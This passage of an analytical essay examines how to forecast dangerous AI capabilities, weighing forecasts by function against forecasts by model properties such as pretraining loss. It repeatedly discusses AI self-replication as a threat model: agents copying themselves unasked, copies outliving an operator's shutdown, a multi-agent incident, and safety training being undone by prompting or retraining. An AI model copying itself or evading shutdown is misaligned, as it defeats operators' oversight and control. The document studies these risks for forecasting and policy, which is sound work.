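P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

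The factor A scales the peak to 1, and the curves are also made steeper when the limits are close together. The result is a hill, with high chances of success between the limits. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and an overly cautious one takes the $10. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the hill turns back into the capability curve.

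Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the propensities of models from six families. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either did alone. This is good evidence that distinguishing the two helps predict task performance. It is less directly useful for predicting danger, because the formula measures success at the assigned task, and a model could do that task perfectly while also copying itself to another machine.

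The measurements are also rough. Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities. One language model wrote the test items, and another judged which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer. The judge's range of levels exactly matched the writer's for only 30.5% of about 8,400 items, although both ends of the range were within one level for 83.2%.

Affordance is the third ingredient. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses the term for the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings give it for affecting the world. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express. An agent may have every skill that replication requires and still be unable to replicate because it has no network access. Design researchers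 and sociologists often use the word for what a technology offers people, rather than what its surroundings offer it. In *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning*, Davis (2022) describes affordances as how a technology's features shape, but do not determine, what people do with it.

A hypothetical example shows how access, propensity and capability combine. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks. It has money and open network access in one task in 100, tries to copy itself unasked in one in 1,000 of those, and succeeds in half of its attempts, so the expected number of escapes is five. If its operators grant the same access in one task in ten, the expected number rises to 50, with no change in capability or propensity. A forecast that copies *will* escape therefore needs estimates of how often systems get the access, how often they try, and how often they succeed.

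Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers already have to examine capabilities, propensities and affordances, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP reports that the code's examples include evading human oversight as a capability, and lawlessness and unreliable performance as propensities. Unreliability is an awkward example of a propensity. A system that succeeds at a task half the time when instructed to do it may have no tendency to do anything else, and most of the formal definitions above would treat its success rate as part of its capability.

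### Who or what has the capability

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat the scaffold as part of the background conditions. They regard this division as largely a convention. If testers hold some feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) similarly separates what identifies the thing being tested, such as its version and parameters, from its operating context, such as its tools and run-time compute budget.

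Either convention can express the same facts. "These weights, with the best scaffold available in 2028" means much the same as "any system built on these weights by 2028". Problems arise when a forecaster names the weights but leaves out the scaffold and the date.

Suppose that, in the five-step problem, a scaffold checks each step and allows the model up to ten attempts at it. If the checks are perfect and the attempts are independent, the chance of completing a step rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97. The chance of completing all five steps rises from 0.24% to about 87%, with the same weights. Real checks are less reliable, and a model that fails once for lack of knowledge will often fail again for the same reason, so 87% is an upper limit. Still, the example supports the view of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, that capabilities and risks increasingly come from scaffolds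 and run-time compute as well as from the models.

For most threat models, it is natural to attribute a dangerous capability to the whole system, but theft is an exception. Suppose a developer's filter blocks every harmful output, so that the system customers use lacks a harmful capability that the underlying model still has. A thief who copies the weights doesn't take the filter, so a forecast about theft should address what the weights can do in a scaffold the thief chooses.

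A group of agents can also do things that none of its members can do alone. Suppose one agent can obtain servers but can't install software on them, a second can install software, and a third can earn the money to pay for the servers. Only together can they keep a copy running. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which many agents acted together, makes this more than a theoretical possibility. The conditional analysis extends to groups fairly easily, because an evaluator can give the group an assignment, change it, and see whether the group's output changes accordingly. But the forecast needs a rule for what counts as a group, because otherwise all the world's computers and their users would count as a single system that can do everything anyone can do. Requiring a shared assignment or communication channel would work.

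In other threat models, the capability belongs to a person using an AI. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model even if the model can't create any by itself, but they leave the analysis of such claims to other work. Carro and colleagues exclude studies of real-world effects from capability evaluation, including studies that treat an AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people. Resolving a forecast that novices will be able to make a weapon with AI help requires an intervention study of this kind, because a test of the AI alone would leave out the novice.

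### Systems that can but never do

A model that safety training has taught to refuse to copy itself to a server may still have the capability, even if it never does so in testing or in use. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often a model tries, and that a suitable prompt or a little further training can undo the change.

They find the case harder if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. One fix they take from the philosophy of human ability is to require that some action be practically available to the model, and that trying this action would lead to success.

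*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways of thinking about capabilities that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Under the first, a model has a capability over a specified set of inputs if its outputs on those inputs match what the capability would produce, so a model that never copies itself on any of those inputs lacks the capability to copy itself. Under the second, a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even if the circuit's neurons are never active.

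Researchers can sometimes bring out a model's unused abilities by changing its internal activity while it runs, which is called steering. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model's activity with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They then converted the difference for use in a 7-billion-parameter model and added it to that model's activity. The smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training or the step-by-step prompt. They call a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if it requires training.

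A forecast's stated conditions should include the permitted interventions and a budget for them, because these depend on who might try to bring the capability out. A customer with a chat window can only change the prompt, whereas a thief with the weights can retrain the model or alter its activity. Harding and Sharadin suggest that how hard a capability is to reach could be measured by the compute needed to bring it out through further training.

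### Whether AI systems with the same function form a kind

Some philosophers deny that artefacts fall into real kinds. In this debate, a real kind has criteria that settle when two of its members are the same thing and when a member survives a change. Shared function seems too weak to supply these criteria, since a folded chair can't seat anyone and it is unclear whether it is still a chair. Ferrario tests whether a stronger set of criteria works for AI. These combine an artefact's function with its operational principle (how its parts work together) and its normal configuration (the generally accepted arrangement of those parts).

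Unlike electric kettles, AI systems do poorly on this test. Ferrario argues that AI systems with the same function share no universal operational principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on the society that builds and uses them. They generally have no standard configuration either. Ferrario replaces the missing principle with a trustworthiness profile, a list of commitments such as "accuracy above 90%", rather than concluding that AI kinds are unreal. Two systems of a kind are then identical at a given time if they have the same function, the same profile and the same overall level of trustworthiness. Two parcel-sorting machines with different neural networks can therefore count as the same sorting robot, though Ferrario imagines their managers resisting this result.

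Forecasters can predict capabilities by function even though function does not define a real kind. The forecast "Some vehicle will carry a person across the Channel this year" can come true without a theory of what balloons, boats and aeroplanes have in common. The forecaster has to define what counts as a crossing, but not what makes two vehicles the same. A forecast about one named product should also specify which updates still count as the same system, because the developer may retrain it before the deadline.

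The argument does limit what people can infer from a function. Two systems that can both replicate may work differently, fail differently and respond to different safeguards. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from psychology. Centaur is a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions to predict behaviour. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without this training predicted human choices in one standard experiment about as well when given only retrieved information about it. Matching human behaviour therefore does not show that a system works as a human mind does. Similarly, a forecaster can predict self-replicating AI without predicting what would stop it.

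Ferrario's notion of function also differs from the one a forecaster needs, because its most detailed level includes structure. The levels run from "predict a score" through "predict a score from financial data" to "predict a score from financial data with a neural network of a given size". A forecast at the last level would again be about a model.

### A working definition

In a forecast, a dangerous function is an effect that plays a role in a described path to harm. The forecaster predicts that a specified system would produce this effect, in stated conditions and at a stated success rate, if someone set it to do so. The forecaster doesn't specify how the system would produce the effect, and nobody has to have intended it.

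The format resembles one from research on automated planning. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes each capability by its preconditions, meaning what must be true beforehand, and its effects, meaning what is true afterwards. Its method infers both by querying the system, without access to the system's internal model. The replication forecast could take the same form, with numbers chosen here only for illustration:

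- **Bearer:** any AI system, including a group of agents with a shared assignment.
- **Preconditions:** an instruction to replicate, open network access, $1,000, and no human help after the start.
- **Effect:** three copies running for a week on machines that the system obtained itself.
- **Rate:** success in at least one of ten attempts.
- **Role in the path to harm:** the copies keep running after the operators shut down the original.

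The role gives the forecaster a reason to choose one threshold over another. If operators and hosting companies would need a month to find and remove the copies, a one-week survival threshold is too low, because surviving for a week doesn't show that shutting down the original would fail.

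## The case for stating forecasts by function

With a working definition of a dangerous function, a forecaster can write a forecast that leaves out the model altogether. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Harm depends on the effects a system has.
2. Many structures can produce the same effect.
3. Forecasters know less about future structures than about the effects they fear.
4. People can check whether an effect has occurred when the date comes.

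If all four premises are true, a forecast by function covers the events that people need to prepare for, and a wrong guess about design can't make it wrong. The premises don't strictly prove that forecasts should be stated this way, because model properties could be so much easier to predict that forecasting them is still better. Each premise also faces its own objection.

### Harm depends on effects

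Suppose an AI system encrypts a hospital's patient records and demands a ransom. The doctors can no longer look up anyone's allergies, whether the system is a transformer, some other kind of network or twenty small programs working together. A hospital deciding when to start keeping offline copies of its records needs to know when such an attack will become possible and how much damage it could do.

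In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe most of the dangers by what AI could do rather than by its architecture. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they warn that AI hackers and virologists could help small groups cause catastrophes. They also describe possible superweapons by their effects, such as locating submarines that carry nuclear missiles or suddenly destroying a country's critical infrastructure.

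Their proposals for preventing harm do depend on structure. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists, and protect model weights from theft. An official might fairly object that a forecast about AI virologists doesn't help decide which chips to track. The people trying to stop the hospital attack also care about structure, because shutting down one large model is different from finding twenty small programs.

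This objection shows that planners need to know about structure, but not that forecasts should specify it. An official who expects AI virologists by 2028 can separately believe that such systems would need many chips, and control chips for that reason. If researchers then get the same skill out of an ordinary office computer, the official can see that the controls no longer work and that the danger remains. An official who had instead forecast "a model trained on 100,000 advanced chips" could see the deadline pass without such a model and wrongly conclude that the danger had not arrived.

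### Many structures can produce the same effect

In a function-means tree, each function can have several alternative means below it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies much the same idea to AI. He recommends describing AI by the services it provides, such as translation or aircraft design, instead of by the systems that provide them. This approach comes from software engineering, where programmers specify what a component must do for the rest of the program and leave its inner workings open. Drexler starts with a behaviour and asks how someone could implement it, instead of starting with a complex system and asking how it will behave.

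Stating forecasts by function widens what counts as advanced AI. Drexler argues that a coordinated pool of AI resources could do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and automate the development of better AI, even if no part of the pool resembled a mind. Developing new skills would be one more service that some components perform for others. Many earlier writers instead imagined a single artificial mind that improves itself. A forecast about "a self-improving agent" would miss a pool of AI resources, even if the pool had all the same effects. Drexler also argues that agents which rewrite themselves would add little of value to these services. Someone can reject this claim about structure and still accept the advice to state forecasts by function.

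A critic could reply that a structure can be possible but unlikely. Most leading models are transformers, so a forecaster who names transformers may lose very little. The loss depends on how likely the capability is to arise by other means.

Take the replication forecast, and suppose that three means could achieve it by the end of 2028, with these invented chances:

- a single agent built on a transformer: 0.30
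- a single agent built on some other network design: 0.10
- a team of agents, none of which could do it alone: 0.15

If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.54, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.46. A forecaster who names only the single transformer agent will publish 0.30, which leaves out about a third of that probability.

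In practice the means probably aren't independent. For example, all three might have to get past the identity checks of companies that rent out servers. Suppose strict checks would stop every means, but there is an even chance that the checks stay lax. With lax checks, the three means have chances of success of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.30. Each means has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.39.

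The total chance of replication is lowest, at 0.30, if the other two means succeed only when the single transformer agent does too. It is highest, at 0.55 (the sum of the three chances), if no two of the means can both succeed, perhaps because developers drop the other approaches once one works. To narrow that range, the forecaster has to judge how the means are related.

The critic is right when the other means are unlikely. If the second and third means had a chance of only 0.02 each, the total under independence would be 0.33, and a forecast that named only the transformer agent would be slightly too low. That may well be the case for next year, since most of the systems that could matter already exist or are in training. Over ten years, the other means have more time to catch up. A forecaster can also overlook a means. Since an extra means can never lower the total, a forecaster who suspects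 that the list is incomplete should treat the total for the known means as a minimum.

### Why people misjudge the total

The forecast "A transformer will replicate itself by 2028" combines two claims, that some system will replicate itself by 2028 and that the system will be a transformer. A combination of claims, or conjunction, can't be more probable than either claim alone. People often judge it to be more probable, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy.

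For their 1983 article *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people that year. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though any flood that fitted the second description would also fit the first. Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a conference in 1982. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%.

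The earthquake gives people a story about how the flood would happen, and a named architecture may do the same for an AI forecast. The extra detail can make the forecast sound more likely even though it makes the forecast less likely to be true.

Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related error in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. People give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen, which is called the unpacking effect, presumably because they don't think of all the ways unprompted.

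The unpacking effect complicates the case for stating forecasts by function. Whether any system will replicate itself is a packed question, so people who answer it without unpacking it will tend to guess too low. But unpacking can also push estimates too high. In the same study, the estimate for deaths from unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when Tversky and Koehler listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. Together, the unpacked estimates for natural and unnatural causes add up to 126% of deaths.

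A forecaster can get some of the benefit of both approaches by wording the question by function, estimating each possible means separately, and then combining the estimates as in the replication example. The arithmetic prevents double counting, but it doesn't correct the separate estimates, any of which could be too high because the story behind it is persuasive.

### Forecasters know less about future structures than about the effects they fear

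This premise can look wrong for AI, because an engineer at a leading company can often describe the next model's architecture months before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Forecasters also cannot list every effect in advance, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves accept that some superweapons cannot be foreseen today.

The premise is more plausible for effects that people have already named, and for dates several years away. Electricity generation is an example. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares nuclear power, whose first commercial plant opened in 1956, with solar cells, first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Anyone at the time could have named the function, generating electricity cheaply, but it was much harder to know which technology would get cheaper. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen by a factor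 of two or three, while the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* also forecast breakthrough technologies poorly, and attributes this to a likely emphasis on advances in science. The paper proposes watching instead for components that improve rapidly over long periods, such as computer chips. This counts against choosing technologies by their scientific promise, but it does not support ignoring their structure.

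### A century of functional trends

Koh and Magee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provide more direct evidence. They measured how well people could perform a few basic functions over more than a century. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) uses a table of five operations (transform, transport, store, exchange and control) that people perform on matter, energy or information. Their 2006 paper covered the storage, transport and transformation of information, and the 2008 paper did the same for energy.

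Their metrics generally divide something people want by what they give up to get it. One metric for energy storage, for example, is watt-hours per kilogram. They fitted trends to the best performance of each period, whichever technology had achieved it. Most of the series begin between 1850 and 1896 and end between 2002 and 2005. Those for storage per dollar begin later, in 1920 for information and 1950 for energy.

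| Operation | Information: improvement per year | Energy: improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | per unit of volume, 20.8%; per dollar, 26.2% | per kilogram, 2.8%; per litre, 3.7%; per dollar, 3.1% |
| Transport | bandwidth, 18.9%; bandwidth per length of cable per dollar, 19.1% | power times distance, 13.2%; the same per dollar, 4.3% |
| Transformation | calculations per second, 36.8%; the same per dollar, 30.9% | power per kilogram, 5.3%; per litre, 4.6%; per dollar, 6.4% |

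At 36.8% a year, performance doubles about every two years. At 2.8% it takes about 25 years.

The technologies behind each function changed several times. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed the information data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). The storage data start with punch cards and continue through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks. The calculation data start with mechanical calculators and continue through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Koh and Magee found that performance kept rising through such changes, usually without a sudden jump.

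Individual technologies did level off. Alternating-current power lines improved for decades and then showed signs of reaching a limit, while newer high-voltage direct-current lines continued the trend. Koh and Magee can't tell whether the older lines slowed down first or whether engineers lost interest in them once newer ones appeared. Of the 14 metrics, only the power that a dollar buys in an engine or motor showed clear signs of levelling off as a whole. It had barely improved in 60 years, possibly because engines also had to become quieter, cleaner and more efficient.

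A forecaster who extrapolates from one technology can greatly underestimate how far a capability will improve. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (2008), Magee fits an S-shaped curve to Gordon Moore's original data on the number of components per computer chip. The curve flattens out below 10,000, but by 2008 the actual number was about a billion.

Koh and Magee suggest that a function keeps improving because engineers build on everything they already know, including what they learned from older technologies. If performance P improves at a rate proportional to its current level, then dP/dt = kP, and P grows exponentially. This explanation is reasonable, but it assumes that knowledge carries over from one technology to the next. Koh and Magee note that if it didn't, the rate of improvement could change suddenly.

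The results for energy are less consistent. Storage per kilogram improved by 2.8% a year for batteries, 11.1% for flywheels and 14.8% for capacitors, though capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. If the battery and capacitor rates continued, capacitors would overtake batteries in about 40 years, and energy storage as a whole would then start improving much faster. A forecaster who tracked only the best performance would not anticipate this. Koh and Magee accept that grouping technologies by function is less useful for energy than for information, because no single rate describes each function. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* groups technologies more narrowly, by both their general function and the body of knowledge they use to achieve it.

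### Whether hindsight made the trends look smooth

Koh and Magee chose their metrics already knowing which technologies had succeeded, so the trends may look smoother than they would have to a forecaster in 1900. They found no metrics for energy transport in earlier publications, so they devised their own. The choice of metric mattered, because power times distance improved by 13.2% a year, while power times distance per dollar improved by only 4.3%. They also used only the best performance of each period, which hides the technologies that stagnated or failed.

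Some features of the study reduce this worry. Koh and Magee took the operations from a general table rather than searching for smooth curves, and they included the metric that had levelled off. An exponential curve fitted the data better than a straight line for all eight energy metrics. But Koh and Magee studied only six of the table's fifteen combinations, and they could have chosen other metrics for those six.

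Sood, James and colleagues (2012) reach a less encouraging result in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They studied 25 technologies in six markets and found that performance tends to stay flat for a while and then jump. Their model of steps and waits predicted performance better than the smooth curves they compared it with. They also point out that new technologies often bring new kinds of performance. Makers of bulky cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on screen resolution until flat screens made compactness a selling point. A forecast of resolution alone would have missed much of what buyers came to care about.

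These findings are more compatible with Koh and Magee's than they seem. A trend made up of jumps can look smooth over a century, and taking the best of many technologies smooths it further. But a forecast for 2028 covers only about two years, so the timing of a single jump could determine whether the forecast comes true.

Testing a method on the past without letting it use later data is a better check against hindsight. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

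y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock. Shocks add up over time, so forecasts become less certain further ahead. When tested, the model predicted the size of its own errors well. It gives about a 5% chance that solar modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) similarly tested six formulas on 62 technologies. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of the total amount produced.

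Both tests support extrapolating from past trends, but neither shows that functions are easier to forecast than structures. They use the costs of individual technologies, so if anything they show that a forecaster can name a technology and still do reasonably well. To test the claim directly, a researcher would choose functions and metrics using only what people knew at some past date, extrapolate the trends across changes of technology, and compare the errors with those of forecasts that named a technology.

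Even a well-chosen functional trend may not give a precise date. The 2011 reanalysis found that the doubling times of all six information series had shrunk over time. Several kinds of accelerating curve fitted the past about equally well but diverged widely when extended a few decades. For AI, this evidence makes it reasonable to expect a capability to keep improving after the current architecture reaches its limits, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the capability will cross a particular threshold by 2028.

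### People can check an effect when the date comes

A tester can give a system the stated tools and money and count its surviving copies without knowing how the system works. The test would still be possible if the developer kept the design secret, or if nobody had thought of the design when the forecaster wrote the question. The main objection to forecasting by function is that the words people use for functions, such as "autonomous" and "dangerous", are vague, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is probably vaguer.

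Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers a way to examine this complaint. The paper sets out five criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute:

- **Testability:** competent people could agree on the result of a test.
- **Breadth:** the system has to succeed in many different fields, and nobody can choose convenient ones afterwards.
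- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether the system must act without prompting.
- **Standard:** the definition specifies what the system has to match, for example which humans.
- **Stability:** results from different years remain comparable.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones applied the criteria to five kinds of definition:

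| Definition of AGI | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches or exceeds humans on most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
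| learns unfamiliar tasks efficiently | high | high | partial | high | partial |

All five definitions describe what a system can do and leave its architecture open, yet their ratings range from mostly low to mostly high. This suggests that a definition by function need not be vague, and that much depends on how carefully its author writes it. However, Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would agree. The criteria are also meant for public verdicts. Aguilera Briones notes that a forecaster would weigh them differently and give more credit to definitions that follow a measurable trend.

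*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, states the functional view most clearly of the five. One of its principles is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, so a system doesn't have to think like a human or be conscious to qualify. It rates performance, generality and autonomy on separate scales. The performance scale runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than every human. The rating for testability is only partial because Morris and colleagues describe what a good set of tests would require but don't provide one.

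The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim can be true if beating the adult on a suitably chosen set of tasks is enough, but it is false if AGI requires matching the adult in all ten mental abilities, because those systems had serious weaknesses in some of them, including long-term memory.

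The definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until OpenAI reached AGI. According to public reports, OpenAI could at first decide for itself when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration, and in April 2026 they agreed on new payment terms that no longer depended on technological milestones. They haven't said why, so the change doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable. But both companies had good reason not to let large payments depend on a word with so many meanings.

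Most dangerous functions are narrower than AGI, which makes them easier to define. The illustrative replication rule, which requires three copies to run for a week on machines the system obtained itself, does well on most of these criteria. Unlike the word "dangerous", the rule is testable, because a tester can count the copies. It also excludes human help and doesn't depend on a comparison with people. Breadth doesn't matter, because the forecast isn't about general ability.

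A precise rule has an arbitrary cutoff, so copies that ran for six days would not count. A forecaster can reduce this problem by borrowing the idea of levels and giving separate probabilities that the copies will last a day, a week and a month. If the copies then last six days, people can still judge the one-day forecast and see how close the system came to the one-week threshold.

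## The case for stating forecasts by model properties

A developer can measure how well a new model predicts text as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone connects the model to a tool, and can estimate its training compute even earlier. Nobody can count a system's surviving copies until the system exists. Measuring prediction also takes only one run over a fixed body of text, whereas the demanding capability tests that Karnofsky wants are slow and expensive to prepare.

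The case for wording forecasts by model properties rests on four premises. The first three are that these properties can be measured early and cheaply, that they drive what models can do, and that they give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. The fourth is that some hazards consist in the way a model is built, so a forecast of them has to describe structure. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how far pretraining loss supports this case, and each published figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

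### What a loss figure means

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To measure pretraining loss, testers take text that the model has not seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the logarithms of those probabilities and change the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

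A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

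That small change in the number corresponds to a very large change in what the models can do. Pachocki thinks the number matters because most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a compressor, a program that stores data in less space by exploiting its regularities. Prediction and compression are equivalent, since a good predictor can give short codes to likely text. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. Being able to follow a proof helps a model predict its next line, so a model that gets better at prediction can gain abilities that nobody trained for separately.

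Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

The window can be given a rough date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six, which puts the window in the spring of 2027. At the slower rate, they would need almost three years to reach 0.70. The date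 is uncertain because the faster line rests on less than a year of models, but a forecast of "transformative capabilities" gives no basis for even a rough date.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan set the losses of both companies' models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability index. 机器之心 reports these values among others:

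| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only within one company. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than ten points.

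Kaplan attributes gaps like these to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so leaves pretraining loss unchanged. Pretraining loss can fail to reflect progress for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Someone forecasting danger from OpenAI's pretraining loss alone would have concluded that little was happening at the company between 2023 and late 2025, while it was learning to build models that reason at length before they answer.

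Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper one. This makes loss more useful to forecasters than to regulators. A forecaster who expects a loss of 0.225 can reasonably expect at least the abilities that earlier models had at higher losses, but a regulator can't conclude from a high loss that a model is safe.

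Anthropic's figures also support Pachocki's view more strongly over a longer period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the November internal model, loss fell by 0.054 and the score rose by almost 46 points, and no later Claude model in the table has both a lower loss and a lower score. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning presumably improved over the same period, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise came from better prediction. Another reason for caution is that METR, according to 机器之心, found that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores sped up far less in 2026 than improvement in its loss.

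None of these scores measures a danger directly. But Kaplan's comparison is evidence that loss can be a very poor measure of general capability at a given moment, and a poor measure of general capability will probably miss some dangerous functions too.

The figures support the premise about early measurement. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in early December. The two models scored 175.8 and 179.4, respectively. An Anthropic employee who saw the August loss could have made a good guess at what customers would be using by the end of the year. Outsiders could not, because Anthropic published the figure only in December. A forecaster looking two years ahead has neither a loss nor a test result for the future models, and has to predict whichever one the forecast is about.

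### Comparing loss between companies

A forecast such as "some model will reach a log-perplexity of 0.70" is harder to check than it looks, because the figure depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Smaller tokens are easier to predict. After "elec", for example, "tion" is a fairly safe guess.

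Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If the first developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second splits it into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.52. A rule that stops developers whose loss falls below 0.70 per token would stop the second but not the first, even though their models predict equally well.

Dividing by words or characters is a simple fix, because it gives both models the same figure. Manheim reports that OpenAI employees quickly said this adjustment would not be hard. The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, which outsiders can't inspect, and a model can get better at predicting one company's code without getting better at much else. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for its change of tokens between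 GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

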